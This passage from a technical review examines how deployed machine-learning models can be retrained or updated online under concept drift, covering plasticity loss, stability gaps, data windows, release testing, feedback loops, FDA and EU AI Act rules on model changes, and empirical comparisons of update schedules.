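U runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for weights whose removal would raise the loss more. A weight with U = 0.9 gets a tenth of the normal update, while one with U = 0 gets the full gradient and noise. After an abrupt change, this could slow the network's adaptation at first, because the protected weights are the ones that were useful for the old relation.

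Another option is to keep the weights from wandering too far in the first place. The operator saves the initial random weights θ₀ and adds a penalty to the loss at every step:

loss + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Finally, the operator can raise the learning rate again. Lyle and colleagues rescale each layer's weights to their original size after every step, so that the effective learning rate can't shrink unnoticed. They then raise the rate, either on a fixed schedule or when they detect a jump in the loss, and lower it again afterward. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on all of it for another 70. With this method, the final accuracy was the same regardless of how much data the networks had started with. Raising the rate without rescaling the weights didn't give the full benefit.

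When labels are late, it is better to raise the learning rate on a fixed schedule. Lyle and colleagues found that the increases needn't coincide with changes in the data. A higher rate can cause a sharp drop in accuracy at first, so the increases are best made on a copy of the model that isn't serving predictions.

### "Same accuracy, twice as fast"

Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, combined several remedies and measured how much computing they save. Their main test trains a ResNet-18 on 70 classes of CIFAR-100, then adds the other 30 and continues on all the images. They made four changes to the second round:

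- They applied shrink-and-perturb with λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.001.
- They added the penalty for moving away from the initial random weights.
- They drew the 10% easiest and the 10% hardest old images only a tenth as often as the rest.
- They let the learning rate fall to its minimum in a quarter of the usual number of steps.

The speed-up is the number of steps an unmodified fresh network needed to reach its final accuracy, divided by the number the modified network needed to reach the same accuracy. A dash means the modified network never reached it.

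| Changes | Continued: accuracy | Speed-up | Fresh: accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – | 65.9% | 1.0 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 66.4% | 1.2 | 65.1% | – |
| Penalty | 68.6% | 1.7 | 67.9% | 1.5 |
| Sampling | 66.7% | 1.3 | 66.6% | 1.3 |
| Short schedule | 64.2% | – | 63.7% | – |
| First three | 69.5% | 1.8 | 68.3% | 1.5 |
| All four | 68.3% | 5.3 | 63.7% | – |

The 5.3-fold saving overstates the benefit of continued training, because the fresh network used for comparison lacked the penalty, which improves fresh training too. Against a fresh network with the penalty, the saving was 2.6-fold on half the usual schedule and 4.3-fold on a quarter. Verwimp and colleagues' headline figure is also below 5.3, at "up to 2.7x". The fairest comparison is in the last row, where both networks had the same changes and the same short schedule, and the continued network was 4.5 points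 more accurate. The old weights are therefore worth keeping, provided that the operator prepares them first.

They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, two subsets of ImageNet with 100 and 200 classes, and product photos from a shopping website. On half the usual schedule, the combination reached the accuracy of unmodified fresh training 2.2 to 3.1 times as fast and finished 1 to 4 points higher. Simply continuing from the old weights ranged from 2 points worse than training from scratch to slightly better. This loss in accuracy is smaller than in most of Ash and Adams' ResNet results on CIFAR, perhaps because those experiments used neither data augmentation nor a learning-rate schedule.

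The savings were larger when new data made up a smaller share of the total, as they do in most weekly retrains. They also grew over ten successive updates of five classes each. When the new data were customers' photos of the same products, simply continuing from the old weights was nearly as fast as the full method but clearly less accurate.

Results from Verwimp and colleagues cast doubt on the usual explanation of shrink-and-perturb. Ash and Adams suspected that warm starts fail because new examples produce much larger gradients than old ones. Verwimp and colleagues also saw this difference, but it was gone after about 100 of 39,100 steps. They also found that stronger shrinking generally helped, while the amount of noise made no visible difference.

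In all of these tests, the old labels were still correct and the old images counted in the final score, neither of which is true after concept drift. The sampling rule also needs care, because the hardest old examples in card data may be the rare frauds.

### Whether artificial tasks resemble a weekly retrain

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that abrupt changes, such as randomly shuffling a network's inputs, exaggerate how much networks lose their ability to learn new tasks. A sales forecaster never faces such a sudden shuffle. When they repeatedly assigned new random labels to handwritten digits, a plain network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Coarser steps gave results in between.

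Their blended labels pass through a stage where every answer is equally likely, which might itself keep the network from becoming overconfident. But gradual change also helped in a language task where they mixed examples from the old and new tasks instead of blending labels. They prove that a network can follow gradual change indefinitely if its loss is bowl-shaped around the current solution and each change is small, but real networks may not meet these conditions.

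Other evidence suggests that gradual change isn't enough to prevent the harm. Ash and Adams' warm starts did harm even without drift. Dohare and colleagues still found a decline when they shuffled the digits only once every million examples, and larger networks declined too, though more slowly. In another of their tests, a simulated robot lost its ability to walk in surroundings that never changed, although its own behaviour kept altering the data it learned from.

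The number of training steps also matters. Each ImageNet pair took 250 passes over 1,200 images in batches of 100, or 3,000 steps, so 2,000 pairs took 6 million steps. A forecaster that continues training for 3,000 steps every week would take 38 years to reach that total, while a recommender that takes one online step per second would take 69 days. Loss of plasticity is therefore a more plausible danger for online updating than for weekly retraining, although the growing CIFAR-100 test suggests that 20 long retrains can be enough to cause it.

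None of these experiments used a real forecaster, so operators have to test their own. As with the error matrix, a falling score may only mean that the later weeks were harder. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) avoids that problem by measuring how much a long-trained model can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget. The operator of a weekly forecaster could train a fresh copy every few months on the same data as the continued model and score both on the following weeks. If the fresh copy scores better, it can replace the continued model as the starting point.

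### How much old data to keep

The operator also has to choose the training data, whichever weights they start from. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes full-history retraining, which uses all the data so far, from a sliding window, which uses only the newest examples. When the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the full history contains many examples whose labels would now be wrong, but a short window may contain too few examples.

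The one-weight predictor from the section on online updates gives a rough guide. Suppose the true mean jumped by J some time ago, n labels have arrived since, and each label has noise variance s². If a share r of the training examples is from before the jump, averaging them all gives

error = r²J² + s²(1 − r)/n

The first term is the harm from outdated labels, and the second is the noise. The error is lowest at

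r = s² / (2nJ²)

or with all the old data if this exceeds 1. For s² = 1 and J = 0.2:

| Labels since the jump | Best share of old data | Error at that share | Error with new data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all of it | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 12.5% | 0.0094 | 0.0100 |

So the operator should drop the old data gradually, and faster after a large jump. With J = 1, the best share falls to 5% after ten labels. A network has far more to learn than one number, so it needs many more than ten examples, but the trade-off is the same. For example, an anomaly detector in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) recovered from drift more slowly with a window of 2,000 examples than with 100, but ended up more accurate.

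*Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (2020) found that the best window is smaller when labels are scarce. This is consistent with the table because the windows there hold a fixed number of labelled examples. If only one case in a hundred gets a label, 1,000 labelled examples reach a hundred times further back than if every case were labelled, so more of them are out of date.

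After an alarm, the operator may not know when the change happened. *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) lists three options: retrain at once on the latest data from before the alarm, wait for a full batch from after it, or mix the two. The first can work because alarms come late, so some of the earlier data may already follow the new relation. Waiting gives cleaner data but leaves the old model in service longer. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that drift detectors don't indicate how much new data a reliable retrain needs, so they don't help with this choice.

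Like a short replay buffer, a window can discard examples that become useful again. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) notes that large groups of nearly identical apps can also fill the window. Žliobaitė recommends using windows for sudden drift and selecting individual examples, whatever their age, for gradual or recurring drift. The operator of a malware detector might keep a few apps of every known type and fill the rest of the training set with recent examples.

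A network that continues from weights learned before the change may keep part of the old relation between inputs and labels, even when every example in its training window is new. Training from scratch on the same window avoids this but also discards general knowledge that still holds, such as how to recognise an edge in a photo. It is therefore usually worth keeping the old weights when there are few new labels, and safer to train from scratch when there are plenty.

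## Preventing drops in accuracy when an update is released

An update that eventually improves a network can make it less accurate at first, and users get worse predictions if an operator releases the weights before accuracy recovers.

### The stability gap

Researchers overlooked these drops for years because they usually scored a network only after it had finished training on each new task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, scored it after every gradient step instead. In one test, a network learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks, with stored images from earlier tasks mixed into its training. After the last task, its accuracy averaged 32.9% over all the tasks, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training averaged only 0.5%. They named these drops the stability gap.

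Larger changes in the data cause larger drops in accuracy. When De Lange and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by a further 80 degrees per task instead of 10, final accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, while the worst accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. They also warn that anyone who controls part of the data stream could cause such drops on purpose, which is a concern in fraud and malware detection.

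Their explanation starts from the gradient with replay, which has two parts:

gradient = α · (gradient on new data) + (1 − α) · (gradient on old data)

Here α is the weight given to the new data. Once a network has finished learning the old data, its gradient on that data is almost zero, so the stored examples barely influence the first steps. They start to correct the network only after it has become worse on them, so replay works partly by reteaching the network what it has just lost.

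A network with only two weights can show this. Suppose its score for familiar loans is a, which should be 0, and its score for a new kind of loan is a + ½b, which should be 1. Training on both kinds equally gives the loss

½a² + ½(a + ½b − 1)²

The weights a = 0 and b = 2 get both kinds exactly right. Starting from a = b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent produces these scores:

| Step | Familiar loans (should be 0) | New loans (should be 1) |
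|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The error on the new loans changes a twice as fast as b, so a changes more at first and makes the scores for familiar loans less accurate. As b adjusts, replay brings a back to zero; otherwise, a would settle at 0.8.

Raising b from 0 to 2 while keeping a at 0 would have avoided the problem. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, argue that such harmless paths probably exist in real networks too, but that ordinary gradient descent doesn't follow them. Their network lost accuracy at each new task even when it trained on all the old images along with the new ones, so a bigger replay buffer can't fully prevent the drop. Removing the part of each gradient that conflicted with the old data brought no clear and consistent benefit.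 *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of drop for four algorithms that learn simulated control tasks by trial and error, again with full access to all past tasks.

### When the gap matters for today's predictions

Most of these tests score the network on old tasks, but an operator wants accurate predictions for the cases arriving now. Accuracy on old tasks still matters if those kinds of cases keep arriving, as when a bank trains on a rush of mortgages but has to score car loans the same afternoon. But if the old relation between inputs and outcomes has permanently changed, a drop in accuracy on old cases does not matter. Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, mention the food-delivery company Grubhub, whose customers' tastes changed so fast that forgetting old preferences was desirable.

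The gap also occurs without drift, and it then directly harms current predictions. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that resumed training on the same collection of text it had learned from. Its loss on held-out text from that collection rose by up to 0.1 before recovering, an increase of about 11% in perplexity. When the model trained on a different collection, its loss on the original one rose by 0.35, or about 42% in perplexity.

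The learning rate probably causes the smaller rise. Training usually ends with a very low rate, and the operator raises it again for the next round. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), a higher peak rate led to a larger initial rise in loss. A weekly forecaster that restarts its learning-rate schedule at every retraining could have the same problem.

### The role of the output layer

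In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) tried to locate the gap within the network. They kept the features that a classifier's earlier layers compute but replaced the output layer with a rule that averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

They measured the gap as the share of earlier accuracy that the network loses at its worst point. On CIFAR-100, divided into five tasks, the gap was 54.0% with the ordinary output layer, 13.9% with averages computed from all past images, and 23.9% with averages that used 2,000 stored images for the old classes. Using averages from the stored images also raised final accuracy from 25.5% to 35.2%. So the features had remained fairly useful, and most of the damage was in the last layer.

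Their network had to add new classes at every task, though, which puts unusual strain on the output layer. A fraud model always has the same two outcomes. De Lange and colleagues also found gaps with fixed classes, but that doesn't show that the output layer caused them. An operator can check whether the output layer is responsible by refitting only that layer on a balanced sample of recent cases. If accuracy recovers, the earlier layers are probably fine.

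### Noise and small buffers

An update can also reduce accuracy by fitting random errors in the labels. In the earlier one-weight example, with a step size of 0.074, suppose five labels in a row are two standard deviations too high. The prediction moves up by about 0.64 standard deviations, nearly three times its usual error, and it takes nine ordinary labels to undo half of that. Limiting how far a single batch can move the weights reduces the damage but slows adaptation.

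Refitting on a small buffer of recent cases causes a more lasting drop. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 one portion at a time, without returning to earlier portions. Every portion had the same mix of images, so there was no drift. Accuracy was about 73% when all 50,000 images came together and about 45% when they came 1,000 at a time. The network learned each portion perfectly but was soon no more accurate on those images than on ones it had never seen.

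Storing 500 old images for replay helped only when the portions were very small. An operator who refits a large network on the last 1,000 labels may therefore lose accuracy even if the data has not drifted. This forgetting is separate from loss of plasticity, which makes the network slower to learn.

### Reducing the drop

The simplest remedy is to make predictions with a running average of the weights, like the slow-moving copy used earlier for pseudo-labels, while training continues on the newest weights. *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles* (Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and Van de Weijer, 2023) reports that this raised accuracy from 26.2% to 36.3% on a stream of 20 image tasks. The running average needs only one extra copy of the network. Combining the predictions of many saved versions took far more memory and reached 32.1%.

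Lee and Storkey averaged the weights from the end of each portion and gained between 4.3 and 11.7 points with their smallest portions. But their data did not drift, so old weights were as relevant as new ones. In the two-weight example, an average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step cuts the worst familiar score from 0.40 to 0.16. After 100 steps, however, the averaged network scores the new loans at only 0.48, compared with 0.87 for the newest weights. Averaging works well when updates are noisy and the data changes slowly, but poorly just after an abrupt change.

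Smaller first steps help when the drop comes from steps that are too large, as it seems to in the language models. They do little when it comes from the path the weights take. With a learning rate of 0.01 in the two-weight example, the familiar score still peaks at 0.397, but after 143 steps instead of 13. *TiC-CLIP* (2023), which studied networks that match images with text, found that starting later training rounds with a gradually rising learning rate slightly reduced their final accuracy. That comparison used final scores, so it doesn't show whether the gradual increase made the early drop smaller.

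Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, do almost the opposite. Their optimiser temporarily multiplies each unit's incoming weights when the network is uncertain, which makes the updates larger. The network also uses the multiplied weights for its predictions, which they find makes the loss less sensitive to each update. The stability gap shrank on several image benchmarks. Those tests had abrupt switches between tasks and full access to old data, so an operator whose data drifts slowly has less reason to try the method.

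Another approach is to restrict which weights can change. If only b is updated in the two-weight example, the scores for familiar loans stay the same and the new loans reach 0.92 by step 100. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which weights are safe to change, but Harun and Kanan had some success with a similar idea. They trained low-rank corrections to a pretrained image network, froze the outputs for old classes, and set each new class's initial output weights to the average features of its images. Combined with softer training targets, this greatly reduced the gap and took 16.7 times fewer updates than training on everything jointly.

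Replay can improve accuracy on the new data as well as the old. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) adapted small language models to mathematics, code and instructions while mixing in general web text. With the best mixture, the models did as well on the new material as ordinary fine-tuning would with up to 1.87 times as much new data. The benefit disappeared when the earlier training had already included 75% of the new material. A predictor that retrains weekly on similar cases is closer to that situation, so replay is more likely to prevent drops in accuracy than to speed up learning.

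Finally, an operator can train a separate copy and release it only once its accuracy has recovered. The operator needs to score the copy on recent cases every few steps, because a score taken only at the end doesn't show how accurate the weights were in between. It's also best not to finish training in the middle of a drop. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) reports that lowering the learning rate just after a spike in loss typically left a language model's final loss at least 0.01 higher.

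### Testing a new version

Before release, the operator scores the old and new models on recent labelled cases that neither has trained on. If the operator tries 20 versions and picks the best, that version's score is partly due to luck, so it needs another test on cases that weren't used to choose it.

The overall error rate isn't enough to judge an update, because it doesn't show how many cases the new model gets wrong that the old one got right. If the new model gets one more case in 100 right, it may have fixed three cases and broken two, or fixed eleven and broken ten. In a model that screens payments, the second update would annoy many more customers, because more payments that used to go through would fail. Some of these new errors come from random differences between training runs. Retraining the old model on the same data with a new random start shows roughly how many to expect from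 this randomness alone.

The number of changed cases also determines how much data the test needs. If b is the share of cases that are newly wrong and c the share that are newly right, the number of labelled cases needed is about

n = 7.85 · (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

Suppose an update raises the error rate from 10% to 11%, with 3% of cases newly wrong and 2% newly right. At the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 3,900 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 11% of cases are newly wrong and 10% newly right, accuracy still drops by one percentage point, but the test needs about 16,500 cases.

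The operator can collect these cases by running both models on the same inputs, with the old model making the decisions and the new one only recording its predictions. In a partial release, the new model makes the decisions for a small share of cases. Each case then has a decision from only one model, so the comparison is less precise. With 5% of traffic going to the new model, the operator needs about 8,000 labelled cases from it to detect the same one-point drop.

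For a card issuer with 10,000 payments a day and a ten-day label delay, and assuming that the new model really is one point worse, this works out as follows:

| Method | Days to collect the cases | Day of the alarm | Extra mistakes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 0.4 | 10.4 | none |
| Release to 5% of traffic | 16 | 26 | 130 |

If the issuer had released the model to everyone, the model would have made 1,000 extra mistakes before the first complete labels arrived. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a month would need about four months to reach 3,900 loans, and the alarm would come two years after that.

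Running the old and new models side by side is a better first test than a partial release, but it can't replace one, because it doesn't show how customers react to the new decisions or whether the new model slows the service down. Some warning signs appear without labels. If the old model flags 1% of payments and the new one flags 3%, the operator will know within minutes, and should find out why before releasing the new model to more customers.

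The operator also needs a stored version of the model to return to, including the code that prepares its inputs. Under online updating, that means saving the weights regularly and keeping them for longer than it takes to detect a problem. In the partial release above, a problem that began on day 0 is detected on day 26, so if the operator kept only the last week's versions, all of them would be faulty. If faulty labels caused the drop, the operator also has to remove them from the replay buffer, or the next update will learn from them again. The stored version may be less accurate than the faulty one if the data has drifted since it was saved, so the operator needs to score both on the newest labels.

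### Predictions that shape their own training data

These tests assume that the labels show what happened, but decisions based on a model's forecasts can affect them. Suppose demand for a bakery's bread alternates between 80 and 120 loaves a day. The bakery bakes the number of loaves its model forecasts, which is the average of recent sales. If it starts by baking 100 a day, it sells 80 on the quiet day and runs out after selling 100 on the busy one. Average sales are 90, so it then bakes 90 a day. The next averages are 85 and 82.5, and the forecast keeps falling towards 80.

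By then the forecast matches recorded sales almost perfectly, so an error rate computed from sales would show the model improving even though the bakery turns away 40 customers every other day. Updating more often speeds up the decline, because each round of sales feeds into the next forecast sooner.

A bakery that sells out of 90 loaves can record that day's demand as "at least 90" rather than "90", much as an advertiser treats a click that may still lead to a purchase as undecided. Baking extra bread on a few random days would also show how much more it could have sold. Recommenders have a similar problem because a video that the model never shows gets no clicks, and without clicks the model continues not to show it. Choosing a small share of recommendations at random gives such videos a chance. A bank can likewise let through some payments it would normally block and observe their outcomes.

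Feedback can also bias the comparison between two versions. If a bakery bakes 80 loaves because the old model forecast 80, and a better model correctly forecasts demand for 100, recorded sales will be 80 and the new forecast will look wrong. The bakery can show that the new forecast was right only by releasing the new model and acting on its forecasts.

### Rules on models that change after approval

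In some fields, an operator also needs permission to change a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must generally review a medical device again if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can avoid repeated reviews with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device. The plan has to describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI.

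Under the 2024 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the manufacturer must set the criteria for accepting a change in advance. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. The manufacturer should also tell users in the labelling that updates may alter how the device performs. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an approved plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device.

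Such a plan suits periodic retraining. A manufacturer could promise to retrain a heart monitor every quarter and release the new model only if it misses no more emergencies than the old one. Online updating is harder to fit in, because every small update would have to pass a test set beforehand, and the labels needed for that test may arrive too late.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to what it calls high-risk systems. These include systems for scoring individuals' credit, such as the loan model in the earlier examples, but not fraud detection systems such as the card-fraud model. The law also covers providers outside the EU that sell their systems there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that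 continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A bank that trains only on the loans its own model approved would have to address this risk.

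An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), has delayed these duties. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. If labels take two years to arrive, a bank that releases a new loan model in December 2026 won't have complete labels for any of the new model's loans until December 2028, a year after the first deadline.

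## Comparing online updating with periodic retraining

An operator who is free to update online still needs to know whether doing so beats periodic retraining. The gain in freshness is easy to calculate. If labels arrive d days late, retrains happen every T days and deployment takes l days, the average staleness is

d + l + T/2 with periodic retraining, and d with online updating

For the card-fraud model in the first section, staleness is 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 days with periodic retraining and 10 days with online updating. If the model ages steadily, online updating avoids 20 days of ageing, however late the labels are. For the loan bank, with labels two years late, a two-month latency and quarterly retrains, online updating would reduce staleness from 27.5 months to 24. If most of the ageing happens in the first year, that reduction may help very little.

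But a full retrain gets more out of the same labels, because it passes over them many times. Few studies directly test which effect is larger.

### 3,933 runs with and without updates

The largest comparison is Dasari's, from August 2026. It used streams of 10,000 artificial examples and 50,000 real ones, the latter taken from the LUFlow network-intrusion records and the LendingClub loans. Drift began halfway through each stream and was abrupt, gradual or recurring. An operator could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and each new model went live 11, 105 or 520 steps after the decision to retrain. Some extra runs used delays of 3 and 2,050 steps.

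There were four schedules: no retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and retraining when the drift detector ADWIN fired. Dasari ran each of them with the model frozen between retrains and again with a small gradient step after every example. These are the average accuracies after the drift began, in percent:

| Data | Update after every example? | Never retrained | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN |
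|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | yes | 77.4 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Artificial | no | 50.5 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| LUFlow | yes | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| LUFlow | no | 28.7 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| LendingClub | yes | 71.5 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| LendingClub | no | 48.9 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 |

The four schedules form six pairs, and comparing each pair on three data sets under three drift patterns gives 54 comparisons. Dasari called a difference practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and was more than half its standard deviation across streams. With updates, none of the 54 differences was practically significant. Nine were statistically significant, but all nine were below 1.5 points. Without updates, 44 of the 54 were practically significant.

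Dasari concludes that updating after every example matters more than the choice of schedule. The table supports this for the artificial data and LUFlow, where online updating without any retraining outperformed fixed-schedule retraining of frozen models by about 12 points. On the loans, it was ahead by only 1.1 points, which is below Dasari's own threshold for a difference that matters. Full retrains slightly lowered accuracy when the loan model was also updating online, because each new model was trained on a small buffer of recent loans and lost what the old one had learned.

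### Why the alarms did badly

With the model frozen between retrains, the results on the artificial data depended on the drift pattern:

| Schedule | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrained | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Under abrupt and gradual drift, the fixed schedule beat both alarms by at least 8.6 points, and these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under recurring drift, where the relation switched every 1,000 steps, the error threshold beat the fixed schedule by 4.1 points, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

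The error threshold failed because false alarms used up its retraining allowance before the drift. At the lowest latency under abrupt drift, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and none after it. The allowances of 5, 10 and 20 retrains also average 11.7, so no retrains were left when the drift came. Accuracy after the drift was 49.3%, about the same as without any retraining.

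A higher threshold would probably have prevented much of this. Dasari set the alarm to fire when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong, but the usual error rate before the drift was already 23.8%. Over only 200 predictions, the rate exceeds 27% by chance about one time in eight. Dasari also tried a threshold of 35% but preferred 27% after a calibration that did not carry over to other streams. At 35%, false alarms should be rare if the frozen model's normal error rate is also near 23.8%. The abrupt change raised the error rate to about 51%, so the alarm would still have fired after about 80 new cases.

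ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual drift, it used only 30% of its allowance. Its settings probably explain this too. Dasari gives ADWIN a window of 500 results and a false-alarm setting δ of 0.002. If the window can't grow beyond 500, the simple formula in the section on retraining gives a limit of at least

√( ln(4 · 500 / 0.002) / (2 · 125) ) ≈ 0.235

so the error rates in the two halves of the window must differ by more than 23 points. The abrupt change raised errors by about 27 points, which is barely enough, and ADWIN did detect it in some streams and miss it in others. The gradual change took 1,000 steps. Within a window of 500, the two halves would differ by only about 6.5 points. A window of 5,000 results could have detected a difference of about 8 points.

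The study is therefore stronger evidence against poorly set alarms than against alarms in general. The retraining budget also favours the fixed schedule. Each stream's budget never refills and the drift starts halfway through, so a fixed schedule is certain to have about half its retrains left when the drift starts. Early false alarms would do less harm if the budget refilled every month. Still, good alarm settings are hard to find before the drift has happened, and a fixed schedule needs no threshold.

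### When a retrain takes longer than the interval

The fixed schedule has 20 retrains per stream of 10,000 examples, one every 500 steps. At the highest latency, a retrain takes 520 steps, and Dasari's system doesn't start another until the current one finishes. The retrain that starts at step 500 goes live at step 1,020, so the system skips the one due at step 1,000 and starts the next at step 1,500. This pattern repeats, so the system starts 10 retrains per stream instead of 20.

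The same thing would happen to a team that plans weekly retrains but needs eight days to train and check each model. The team would release a model every two weeks. Starting each retrain as soon as the last one finishes would fix this. In Dasari's stream, that would give 19 retrains.

Losing half the retrains did surprisingly little damage. Averaged over the three budgets, the fixed schedule lost less than one point under abrupt or gradual drift, and 4.9 points under recurring drift, when latency went from lowest to highest. The error threshold gained 22.4 points under abrupt drift, because a retrain in progress blocked many of the false alarms, and reached 71.7%, slightly above the fixed schedule's average of 70.3%. Dasari still recommends the fixed schedule when latency is high, because it loses only about one point and the skipped retrains are predictable, while a retrain in progress blocks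 many of the retrains that alarms would otherwise trigger.

### A linear model with immediate labels

Dasari's model was logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per input. Such a model loses little by continuing from old weights, as the warm-start experiment showed. A neural network, however, can forget old cases, lose plasticity or need many more steps to learn a new relation. Dasari warns that the gap between updating and not updating may be narrower or wider for deep networks.

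Labels arrived immediately after each prediction, which is unrealistic for loans. Dasari expects late labels to make alarms worse, but they would also hurt online updating. If labels came 1,000 steps late on the artificial stream, the updated model would spend a fifth of the 5,000 steps remaining after an abrupt change at about 49% accuracy instead of 77%. This would lower its average over those steps by about 5.7 points. The fixed schedule would lose about as much, so online updating should keep most of its lead. The lead is less secure if old relations return or if labels for one outcome arrive much sooner than for the other.

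The drift was also severe. Frozen models got only 28.7% of LUFlow cases right, when guessing at random between the two possible answers would have got about 50%. Dasari added artificial changes to both real data sets, on top of the real ones. Most of the frozen models described earlier lost only a few points over months or years, and with drift that mild, any form of updating can recover much less.

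### Forecasting networks compared with frozen copies

Zhao and Shen tested real neural networks with realistic label delays. Besides their own method, they tried the plain online updates described in the section on late labels. These are the squared errors for 24-step forecasts:

| Network | Data | Frozen | Updated online |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | transformers (ETTh2) | 3.156 | 3.223 |
| TCN | electricity consumption | 57.782 | 6.315 |
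| PatchTST | transformers (ETTh2) | 2.880 | 2.092 |
| PatchTST | electricity consumption | 4.207 | 4.143 |
| iTransformer | transformers (ETTh2) | 3.605 | 2.637 |
| iTransformer | electricity consumption | 4.082 | 4.055 |

Across three networks, five data sets and three horizons, updating lowered the squared error in 42 of 45 cases. The three exceptions were all TCN on ETTh2. The average reduction was about 8% for PatchTST and 9% for iTransformer, but most of it came from the two sets of electrical-transformer readings. For TCN on electricity consumption, the reduction was 89%, because the frozen TCN had very large errors there. Even with updates, it did worse than a frozen PatchTST, as did FSNet.

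All of these results compare online updating with networks that were trained on the first 20% of the data and then frozen, not with networks that were retrained periodically. For the hourly ETTh2 data, that means less than five months of training data followed by about a year and a half of test data. Because the training data didn't cover a full year, some of what the updated network learned later may have been ordinary seasonal patterns, which a single retrain after twelve months would also have covered.

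In tests by Zhang and colleagues, combining small and large updates worked better than small updates alone. They argue that a network updated on one example at a time adapts too slowly after a large shift, and that a higher learning rate makes it too sensitive to noise at other times. Their method, D3A, makes small updates but also tunes the whole network on recent examples and altered historical ones, either at a set interval or when an alarm fires. With delayed feedback, it lowered squared error by 32% for TCN, 33.1% for FSNet and 22.2% for OneNet.

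It isn't clear how much the alarm contributed. It compares the average of the last w losses with the average of all n losses since the last reset, using the score

(recent average − overall average) / (σ / √n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. But an average of w losses varies by roughly σ/√w, which is larger. With w = 100 and n = 2,500, the score comes out about five times too high, so noise alone could set off many alarms. D3A may in practice be closer to frequent scheduled tuning. A version with only the set interval would show whether the alarm helps.

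### Fraud labels that take up to a month

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) compares learning from each label as it arrives with learning in batches when labels are late. Its main data came from a bank that wants to predict whether a newly added account number will receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days. The bank learns of most frauds within a few days, but it counts an account as genuine only after 30 days with no known fraud. At most about one case in a thousand is fraudulent.

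This looks like a good setting for online updating, because a model that learns from each label can use September's frauds within days, while a monthly retrain has to wait until early November for the complete set. The models trained on three months of data and then scored about 540,000 cases a month from January to August 2022. Amekoe and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the cases a model ranks as most suspicious are frauds. Random guessing would score about 0.1%.

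The best per-example learner was an adaptive random forest, which scored 14.23%. The batch learners included XGBoost and TabSRA, a neural network for tables:

| Schedule | TabSRA | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 14.82 | 19.92 |
| Retrained monthly from scratch on the newest month | 15.66 | 19.15 |
| Trained further each month from the old weights | 18.25 | – |
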